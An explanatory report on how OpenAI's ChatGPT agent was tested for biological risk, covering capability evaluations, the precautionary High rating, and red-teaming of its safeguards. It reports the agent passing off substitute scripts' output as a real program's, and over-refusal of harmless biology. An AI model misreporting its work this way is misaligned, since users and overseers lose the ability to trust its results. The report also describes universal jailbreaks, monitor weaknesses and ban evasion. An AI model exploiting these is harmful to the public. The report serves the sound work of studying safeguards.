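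SecureBio then gave the agent tasks to do on a computer. One was to write a program that designs pieces of DNA for a common laboratory technique, and the agent got a perfect score in nearly every run. Another tested whether it could get around an established control on access to pathogens. The agent partly succeeded and avoided a mistake that had usually stopped earlier models.

Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. Its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It also handled requests with several parts better, so a user could ask for background, an experimental design and practical help at once without having to combine the answers. SecureBio judged that this gave a malicious user a clearer path to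 harm. It also found the agent more accurate than o3 at identifying which harmful options were most practical.

The virologists had also set out to test the agent's willingness to answer dangerous questions, but OpenAI published no finding about that.

### The fabricated output

The fabricated output came from an evaluation that SecureBio was still developing. The agent had to generate protein sequences with a specialised design program. It could not install or run the program, so it did some research, wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the program's.

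OpenAI did not explain why the program would not run. The limit on what the agent's terminal could download may have been the cause. If so, a restriction that OpenAI introduced to prevent data theft also made the agent less capable in biology.

A malicious user or a drug researcher who relied on such output would get no warning and might waste weeks on worthless sequences. An expert would probably spot the problem by checking how the agent had produced the results, but beginners, who most need the agent's help, are the least likely to check.

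### The product that changed during testing

SecureBio also tested the agent on ten questions from each of two other sets, one on practical work with high-risk human pathogens and the other on general molecular biology. During this testing, the agent's behaviour apparently changed. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, instead of searching, running code and reasoning over many steps. Its scores fell below o3's.

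Those scores are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked normally. OpenAI did not say what caused the change or report that SecureBio had repeated the tests. The published assessment therefore contains no usable result on high-risk human pathogens, arguably the most important subject.

SecureBio's reports from 2026 identify the saved versions of each model that it tested, which makes such a change easier to detect.

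### Could the agent help design new threats?

OpenAI asked biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science whether the model could help create a biological threat that did not already exist. The experts devised scenarios, tried them on a version without safeguards, and compared the conversations with OpenAI's risk thresholds. They rated none of the conversations "Critical", OpenAI's most serious level.

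The model could effectively summarise the published literature on modifying and creating threats. But the experts found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new, feasible and dangerous threats.

This finding is consistent with SecureBio's. Combining published work requires finding and reading it, while a new design has to go beyond the literature and still work. OpenAI did not publish how many experts took part, how long they spent or how many scenarios they tried, so it is hard to judge how thorough their testing was. The finding also does not establish whether the agent could help someone reproduce a known threat, which is the concern behind OpenAI's "High" threshold.

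### What the seven experts thought

Seven more experts in biosafety and biosecurity used the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They tried potentially dangerous tasks and then filled out a survey on how well the agent did, whom it could help, and how it compared with other models and resources.

On average, the biology experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. This is a rating, not the percentage of tasks the agent completed. The experts had no comparison group, and their impressions came from 21 to 35 hours of use in total.

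The agent did best on knowledge tasks, such as finding information about procedures or working out why one had failed, where it performed on average like a subject-matter expert. It did worse on practical tasks, such as operating a biological design program or downloading genomes. Incomplete answers and technical faults may explain part of the difference.

The experts thought the agent would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. It might reduce days of their research to minutes. Someone less experienced, such as an undergraduate who has studied biology, would still need practical skills and the judgement to recognise bad advice.

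Some of the agent's advice was wrong in ways that could set a moderately experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. These errors are compatible with a rating of 7.7, because laboratory work has many steps and one wrong detail can ruin the rest. However, the experts did not consider such errors a reliable barrier. They thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

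### What merging the tools added

In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak explained that the materials for a nuclear weapon are very hard to get, but materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats. Safety from biological threats therefore depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. Barak said that an agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge.

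The tests support this claim about knowledge. A beginner often does not know which papers to look for, which to trust or how they fit together. Suppose a brewer wants to know why an unusual yeast stops growing. One paper might describe the yeast's diet, another its preferred temperature, and a third might correct a mistake in the first. A model that relies on its memory may never have learned these details, but an agent that searches repeatedly can find the papers and compare them.

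The agent had an advantage when it had to keep searching and combine what it found. A browser alone does not explain the improvement, since o3 with browsing also passed 20% on every category of the long-form questions. Browsing also did not raise the agent's virology score above those of earlier models, perhaps because the answers depended on experience that few people write down.

Part of that advantage may come from deep research, which could already do such searches before the merger. SecureBio's published scores compare the agent with o3, not deep research, so they do not measure how much the new product added. Joining the tools more plausibly explains the agent's ability to handle a whole series of related requests.

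The terminal seems to have helped less. The agent wrote good code for the DNA exercise but failed to run the protein design program, and the seven experts found it weaker at carrying out tasks than at assisting with research.

### Agents learned to use the tools

By mid-2026, several AI models could operate the kind of software that ChatGPT agent had failed to operate. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for RAND, a policy research organisation. They let each model run programs and search the web.

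The researchers first checked whether the models could choose suitable software. When a question described a function, such as predicting a protein's structure, many models scored around 80%. When the question described a biological goal and the model had to work out which function it needed, many scores fell to 30–70%. Refusals caused part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

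Lee and colleagues then had the models operate two programs, one that predicts how mutations could help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. The models made ten attempts at each version of a task, and many succeeded in most attempts but seldom in all ten. When they failed, they had usually understood the software but made a single mistake, such as producing a protein of the wrong length. The researchers thought that a person who checked the work and asked questions might prevent many of these failures, even without knowing the software.

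*Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported that the models chose tools well but "repeatedly fell apart" when carrying out a realistic workflow from start to finish. The RAND researchers did not test a complete workflow. Even their harder questions asked only for a suitable tool, and their practical tasks covered basic operation.

The study's tasks were probably easier than ChatGPT agent's, because the researchers supplied the software's code, whereas ChatGPT agent had failed at installing or running its program. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they worked. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks that involved viruses, so their results understate their ability.

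Grok 4.3 repeated a version of the 2025 failure. It often wrongly concluded that its computer was too weak to run the protein design program, then wrote its own simpler code and called the result a "demonstration". Unlike ChatGPT agent, it said that it could not run the real program.

The improvement since earlier models is still large. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI test in which a specially trained GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time at a task using the protein program AlphaFold, while o1 never succeeded.

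### SecureBio's results in 2026

SecureBio's own tests show the same change over a series of OpenAI models. The organisation asks developers for model versions without safety training, like the helpful-only agent. It also asks some companies to pay for its assessments, which is a possible conflict of interest, though it chose its own methods for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reported that agents could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent over many steps. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every human expert on three knowledge tests, including the two that the change in ChatGPT agent had spoiled. On World-Class Biology, it beat all but one expert, who had answered only two questions. It refused so many of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about how well it could do them.

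SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* showed more clearly what models could do with tools. In one test, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions averaged 82% of the originals' performance. The model also achieved the best results so far on every protein design task it was willing to attempt. A person still had to guide it because its judgement was limited.

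OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance on a set of six such rebuilding tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the task's limits on time and computing power. "Designable" roughly means that software predicts the protein would fold as intended.

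Knowledge improved less consistently. On the full World-Class Biology test, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, down from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ProtocolQA it scored 41.4%, still just below the median expert, who had also outscored ChatGPT agent. If OpenAI had counted every refusal as correct, the score would have been 45.4%, slightly above the expert's.

Laboratory results also show the difference between answering questions and using tools. In 2025, ChatGPT agent's own scripts were a poor substitute for a protein-design program, but in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests across five targets found evidence that the proteins attached as intended. Attaching to a target is useful in medicine and does not make a protein dangerous, but the result is stronger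 evidence of design ability than a written test score.

Capabilities had risen across earlier models, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" in the newest model instead of a distinct jump in biology. It still found the model highly capable.

Testers have meanwhile turned to the practical work that the seven experts saw as an obstacle for beginners. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert on an earlier SecureBio test in which models write code for a laboratory robot. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer exercise by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. In simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results.

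## Why was the agent treated as highly capable in biology without proof?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, because it thought the model might have reached that level. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of this.

### What the label means and who decides

Three months before the launch, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rule that a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, such as a biology undergraduate. The help must go beyond what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

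OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The next level up is Critical, for a model that could open new routes.

To rate a model, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have High capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are. The group can conclude that the model has High capability or that it doesn't, or it can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory experiments. OpenAI's list of possible outcomes, which was not meant to be complete, does not include treating a model as High without concluding that it is.

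The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the group recommended treating the release as High and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report behind the finding on safeguards.

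Before OpenAI releases a model rated High in biology, it must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model from theft.

### OpenAI's argument, step by step

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High capability and that the agent was somewhat better. Each recent gain might look minor, but several together could be enough for a model to reach the High threshold. The argument also relies on an assumption OpenAI did not state, that failing to notice when a model reaches the threshold would be worse than adding safeguards too early.

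Suppose a reservoir becomes dangerous at a depth of ten metres, and its gauge is accurate only to within half a metre. If the water rises 20 centimetres a month, no single month's rise looks alarming. An engineer who waits for proof that the water has passed ten metres will open the gates too late.

How well does the evidence support each step?

OpenAI had some grounds for the first one, since o3 had already beaten most expert virologists on written questions. But it did not explain how close "on the cusp" was. On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by June it was preparing for models that would reach the High level, so it did not invent the argument just for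 the agent's launch.

The evidence that the agent was better than earlier models is mixed. It did no better on virology questions, but it was clearly better at combining information from many publications. OpenAI called the overall improvement incremental. SecureBio's testers thought the agent's research skill gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious person, which suggests a larger change than most of the scores do.

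The claim that small gains add up is sound in principle, because OpenAI measures every model against the same 2021 baseline. If it compared each model only with the previous one, its models could far exceed the threshold without any comparison showing it. But gains add up only if they help with the obstacles that stop a novice. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI named laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks. The argument is weakest here, because the agent's clearest gain was in searching the literature, which may help much less with those skills.

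The last step in the argument for treating the agent as highly capable depends on the costs. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the agent was above the high-capability threshold, and that releasing such a model without safeguards would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage would be 0.1 × 0.001 × $100 billion, or $10 million. These invented numbers illustrate how a small probability can justify substantial spending on safeguards. Safeguards also impose costs on biologists whose harmless requests the agent refuses. OpenAI published no estimate of either cost.

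OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which reduces the risk of biological misuse but does not take back instructions that someone has already received. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rules, argues that such misuse is relatively low-stakes because the model can be withdrawn, and predicts that small-scale misuse would come to light before large-scale misuse.

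The argument is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but it does not show that the agent was highly capable in biology. Stronger evidence would probably require an experiment where novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the agent, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

Some press coverage blurred this distinction. In Fortune's article on the launch, Nolan (2025) said the rating meant that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had not found that the model met it, as quotations from its staff later in the article show.

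### Why cybersecurity and AI research were rated lower

OpenAI rated the agent below High in the Preparedness Framework's other two areas, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, mainly because it thought its models were further from the High threshold there than in biology, where it thought they were near it. The agent performed about as well as o3 in both areas, but that can't fully explain the lower ratings, because it was also close to o3 on much of the biology testing.

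A model rated High in cybersecurity would remove an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI gave the agent more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, with 12 attempts at each. The agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on university-level challenges and slightly worse on the high-school and professional ones.

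The tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are more informative about the threshold. In one, the model had to break into a small online shop's network and steal sensitive data from its cloud storage. The other was a deliberately easier exercise on two machines. The agent, o3 and o4-mini all failed both exercises, whether they worked alone or with a rough plan from OpenAI. They succeeded reliably only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. The agent found a username for the shop's web server more often than the other models, but OpenAI thought it had probably guessed it. A model that cannot finish the easier exercise even with a rough plan is well short of automating attacks on defended targets.

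The definition may be too narrow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. CAISI's experts later used ChatGPT agent to help find flaws in the product, and a threshold based on automation could miss that kind of assistance.

A model counts as High in AI self-improvement if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI tested the agent on 97 multiple-choice questions based on the company's job interviews, 477 real software problems, and code changes made by OpenAI employees, and also had it try to replicate ten published AI papers. The agent did no better than earlier models. Browsing did not help it replicate the papers, even though their code was available online.

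### Supporters and critics

OpenAI's Boaz Barak considered the biological risk "very real" but accepted that nobody could be sure the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. According to Nolan, Barak thought releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, also defended activating the safeguards before the evidence was definitive.

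People outside OpenAI also supported the decision. Teran praised it in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Teran considered such precautions essential for emerging technologies, but wanted to know how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect malicious users. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that safeguards should be used when they might be needed, without waiting for proof that they are.

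Zach Stein-Perlman, who had noticed the missing misalignment tests, agreed that the agent might be dangerous in biology but objected that the same might be true of o3. OpenAI had never explained why a model with o3's virology results would not give novices meaningful help. If he was right, OpenAI applied the High rating at least three months late.

This objection is hard to dismiss on OpenAI's own reasoning, because if o3 was close to the threshold and the tests could not locate the threshold precisely, o3 might already have crossed it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published the same month, similarly reported that most of the models tested could not be excluded from the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, a warning level on the lab's own scale. In OpenAI's defence, o3 already had a monitor for biological content, so the two releases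 differed less in practice than their labels suggest.

Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI had not said which test results would worry it. The framework calls for thresholds set in advance, but OpenAI named none in the agent's system card. In September 2026, OpenAI published thresholds for four biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. It had also given three of those tests, in some form, to ChatGPT agent.

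| Test | Threshold published in 2026 | ChatGPT agent (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above the human average, but on an earlier version of the test | 55.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below 42% | 41.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 63.3%, or 90.0% if refusals count as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | No score | 48.4% |

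ChatGPT agent would have missed the thresholds for ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. If OpenAI was already using those thresholds in 2025, the scores alone did not require a High rating, and the group must have used its judgement to assign one.

The thresholds address only part of the complaint, because they show which scores concern OpenAI but not what result would settle whether a model warrants the High rating. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four, counting refusals as correct, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI still described the High rating as precautionary and wrote that laboratory studies might change it.

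### Did OpenAI meet its own security standard?

Security matters for a High model because a thief who copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could run it without OpenAI's monitors and retrain it not to refuse. The framework therefore requires many security controls for High models, including multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular checks by outside auditors.

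OpenAI devoted only a short passage of the agent's system card to security. The passage mentioned access control, restrictions on data leaving OpenAI's systems, monitoring, and teams that look for intruders and insider threats. It neither stated that these measures met the High standard nor mentioned outside audits. OpenAI wrote that it had activated the "associated safeguards", which may or may not include the security controls.

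Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting the standard. He complained that it had not said so, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim. There are good reasons to keep some security details secret, but saying that the company met its own standard would not help a thief. It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI met the standard in July 2025.

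### What the rating changed

Until it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI argued that its models were safe because their capabilities were limited. In April 2025, it wrote that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to release. With ChatGPT agent, the company claimed instead that its safeguards would prevent severe harm even if the model could help someone cause it.

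A failed safeguard is much more serious when a model may be capable enough to help someone make a weapon, because a universal jailbreak then undermines the main reason for thinking the product is safe. A jailbreak of a model too weak to give that help is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The quality of the safeguard tests therefore mattered more for this release than for any earlier OpenAI model. The framework also required OpenAI to publish information about the safeguards of a model treated as High.

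Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its own policy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had not established that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. This argument is simpler than OpenAI's because it doesn't depend on a claim about how small gains add up. Anthropic also said it had activated both the security standard and the misuse standard, whereas OpenAI left this unclear.

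### How OpenAI has rated later models

Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology, again without definitive evidence. It described the decision in nearly the same words.

Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model, GPT-5.3 Codex, specialised in programming. In March, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In July, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not replace the Preparedness Framework during this time, and kept it as the foundation when it published a separate document on its legal obligations in May (OpenAI, 2026).

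As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it had settled what the model could do, but at Critical, the level above High. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. With Astra, OpenAI had the evidence within four weeks. The model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

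OpenAI still described its High rating in biology as a precaution 14 months after it first applied one. This may be partly because testers can safely try a software attack on their own machines, but nobody can responsibly let a novice try to make a biological weapon.

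## How were the biological safeguards tested, and what got past them?

Before launch, outside testers repeatedly got past the safeguards OpenAI had built to stop ChatGPT agent from helping with biological weapons. UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI fixed. FAR.AI found three attacks that beat some but not all of the defences. A group of biosafety specialists made 16 submissions that exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

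OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch. It argued that finding one would be difficult, and that it could detect and ban a malicious user before they did severe harm. It published more evidence for the difficulty of finding a jailbreak than for its ability to stop malicious users in time.

### Four layers of defence

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories. "Weaponization" covered help unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covered detailed help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying something that reproduces itself, such as a virus. A vaccine developer might have good reasons to want such help. "Low-risk dual use" covered general explanations that would not equip anyone to do laboratory work.

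As the first layer of defence, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics.

The second and third layers were monitors that ran on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flagged text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigned the flagged text to a category and determined whether the user could see it. The monitors checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer.

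The fourth layer was account bans. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, looked for users trying to create one. OpenAI could ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

Suppose a vaccine researcher asks for detailed instructions on growing a live virus. The model should give only a general answer. If it gives the details anyway, the classifier should recognise the subject as biology and pass the answer to the reasoning monitor, which should block it. Someone may then review the researcher's account. The layers would treat the same message from a terrorist the same way, because they have little information beyond the text.

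OpenAI designed the safeguards with two kinds of user in mind, the novice in its definition of High capability and an expert who wanted help with a known threat. Outside specialists advising the company had raised the danger from experts.

### What the scores add up to

OpenAI tested the first three layers separately. It reported the monitors' recall (the share of relevant cases they caught) and precision (the share of their alarms that were correct).

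| Layer | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts that biosafety specialists wrote to defeat it | 87.9% safe responses |
| Model training | Risky prompts resembling those of real users | 96.9% safe responses |
| Topic classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Attacks that had beaten an earlier monitor, and borderline cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

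The agent's training was clearly better than that of o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High in biology. On the specialists' prompts, the agent gave unsafe responses 12.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for o4-mini. On the prompts resembling real traffic, the agent's rate was 3.1%, compared with 9.5% for o4-mini.

Specialists' prompts drew an unsafe response 12.1% of the time. The monitors stop such a response only if the classifier recognises it as biology and the reasoning monitor then recognises it as dangerous. If the two fail independently, they stop 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80.4%, of unsafe responses and miss the other 19.6%. About 2.4% of the specialists' prompts (12.1% × 19.6%), or one in 42, would then produce an unsafe response that gets past both monitors. The same calculation gives 0.6% for the prompts resembling real traffic.

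These figures are illustrations rather than estimates because the failures are probably not independent. A prompt that makes dangerous work look like routine research could mislead both the agent and the reasoning monitor, since both are language models. OpenAI also used the same three categories to train the agent and to build the monitors, so a gap in the definitions would weaken several layers at once. Instead of 2.4%, the result could be anywhere from zero, if the monitors caught every response that got past the model, to 12.1%, if they caught none. The monitors did check each exchange at several points, which gave them more than one chance to catch an attack.

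Multiplying the two scores is also misleading because they come from test sets of different difficulty. The classifier scored 96.0% on ordinary traffic, where most people asking about biology make no effort to hide it. It might do worse against an attacker who disguises the subject, and anything it misses never reaches the reasoning monitor. The reasoning monitor scored 83.8% on deliberately hard cases, so it would probably do better on ordinary ones.

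OpenAI could have avoided both problems by running the specialists' prompts through all the layers and counting what got through. It published no such result. It listed a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each monitor, but this presumably means that the monitors were running, not that their decisions were correct.

The monitors can also flag harmless conversations from honest users. On the hard test set, about one in three of the reasoning monitor's alarms was false. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous answers, and it was building a trusted access programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted version.

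### Sixteen specialists and 179 submissions

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published the month before the launch, described working with both biologists and people skilled at breaking AI models, and pairing them for the most sophisticated tests. It gave the reason that people who are good at breaking models rarely know enough biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and biologists rarely know how to break a model.

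For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people who each had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had taken part in the company's earlier biosafety red teaming. Each tester chose a scoring guide based on one of the routes to a biological weapon that worried OpenAI, then tried to get the highest possible score with early versions of the monitors in place.

The specialists submitted 110 conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth a look. In 25 of those 69, the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk.

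The figure of 16 out of 179 submissions (9%) is not an attack success rate, because the specialists submitted what they thought was worth reporting and OpenAI did not publish how many attempts they abandoned. The severity of the 16 is also unclear. OpenAI either fixed each one before the launch or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many fell into each group. If the policy allowed most of them, either the safeguards failed less often than the count of 16 implies, or the policy was more permissive than the specialists expected.

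The campaign's stated aim was to find universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI did not report whether the specialists found any.

### FAR.AI's warning

FAR.AI separately tested the agent for 40 hours. Each of FAR.AI's three attacks got past some layers of defence, but another layer stopped it. This is some evidence that having several layers was worthwhile. OpenAI did not say whether it had fixed the three weaknesses these attacks exploited.

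FAR.AI was more worried that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. An attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system, a weakness engineers call a single point of failure. But FAR.AI thought that checking the agent's reasoning was better than checking only its answers, because the reasoning can reveal what the model thinks the user wants. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

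FAR.AI's next test for OpenAI, on GPT-5, suggests that the warning was reasonable. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's, but that the testers could still "fully bypass all real-time safeguards". OpenAI fixed the weakness before releasing GPT-5. FAR.AI did not describe the attack or say whether it would have worked on ChatGPT agent, which customers were already using.

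### Seven attacks, or more than a dozen?

UK AISI's campaign was the longest and produced the most serious findings. The institute attacked the safeguards over four rounds, starting on o3, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote at launch that it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system for further testing.

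Two months later, OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had produced "more than a dozen" vulnerability reports. This count is broader than the earlier count of seven universal attacks. It covers work on both the agent and GPT-5, up to GPT-5's release in August. It also includes flaws in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and configuration flaws that let harmful text bypass the monitors as it entered or left the product. The seven attacks are presumably among these reports, but OpenAI has not published a list that would confirm this.

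The configuration flaws are another reason to distrust the 2.4% calculation, since even a monitor with perfect recall cannot stop text it never receives. OpenAI found testing the whole product especially useful because it revealed such flaws.

Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected its policy enforcement, or trained its classifiers further. It tested the improved monitors against a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, some written by people and others found by automated methods.

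OpenAI published nothing about what CAISI found when it tested the biological safeguards.

### Help that a real attacker would not have

OpenAI gave UK AISI access that no customer had, including the policy text, the monitors' reasoning, prototypes of the safeguards, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI could switch off individual defences so that the testers could study the others, and it turned off account bans. The two teams met about once a week.

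The testers knew how the safeguards worked, and the measures for detecting attackers were turned off. An outsider might have found some of the same weaknesses, but probably more slowly.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger during testing. Towards the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing one. A real attacker would probably have attracted attention and eventually lost their account.

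The institute's own publications also describe progress, though not specifically for ChatGPT agent. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave the times for a similar comparison in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025. He said that the older model took about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and the newer one took more than seven hours. His team had worked on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but neither the talk nor the report names the models compared.

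Davies attributed most of the improvement to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more intelligent models. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological requests but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects, so strong biological safeguards are poor evidence of how well the same product refuses other harmful requests. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tried, and Davies thought developers were "a long way from cracking it".

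According to OpenAI, all seven known attacks had stopped working by the launch. That doesn't show how hard it would have been to find an eighth. To find out, OpenAI could have had the institute attack the final version for a fixed time and published the result, even if another attack succeeded.

### Would OpenAI have noticed in time?

Testers could find a universal jailbreak in hours, so OpenAI's case depended heavily on catching attackers and fixing jailbreaks afterwards. OpenAI had worked with outside experts to map the steps towards making a weapon from a known respiratory virus, and it concluded that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. The company expected to notice and ban the attacker in that time. It also expected to find published jailbreaks by monitoring social media and its own traffic, and to fix them quickly.

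Critics doubted that OpenAI could stop users from jailbreaking the agent persistently. They also expected a banned user to open another account.

At the illustrative success rate of 2.4%, an attacker would need about 29 independent attempts for an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A Plus subscriber, with 40 messages a month, could make that many. But one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and OpenAI could see most of the failed attempts. UK AISI's experience supports this last point, since developing a universal attack set off many flags.

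The argument is weaker once the attacker has a working jailbreak. If the jailbreak causes the monitors to classify the conversation as harmless, the automated search for accounts to ban may miss it too, because OpenAI used the same categories for both. The attacker could also make the failed attempts on accounts they were willing to lose, then use the finished jailbreak from a new one. Someone who got the jailbreak from another person would have made no failed attempts to detect.

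OpenAI listed the use of several accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit and said it had measures to stop banned users from returning, but it did not describe those measures or publish any test of them. The agent's monthly message limits and the need to pay for each account would have slowed an attacker, though OpenAI did not present either as a biological safeguard.

In the only published test of enforcement, OpenAI sent the red teamers' traffic through its review process for two days. Every red teamer active in that period entered the queue for high-risk human review, and staff then reviewed and banned the accounts.

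This shows that the process could recognise people who were openly attacking the agent. That was much easier than finding one careful attacker among millions of conversations, because all of the traffic came from red teamers. OpenAI did not say how many accounts there were, how long each ban took, or whether any tester had tried to avoid detection or return under another name. UK AISI's work can't be used to answer these questions, because its testers were exempt from bans.

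### The gaps OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI warned that a user might briefly see forbidden biological information in the summary of the agent's reasoning or in the display of its actions, even if the monitors then stopped the answer. It thought this information was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

A user might also collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and put them together. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices had gained little in its experiment. But the experiment used 60-minute quizzes, so it could hardly have detected what a user might gather over weeks, which is how long OpenAI expected a real attack to take.

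Experts also disagree about what counts as dangerous biology. OpenAI tried to set a cautious threshold and thought the agent was more likely to refuse too much than too little.

### A bounty with no published result

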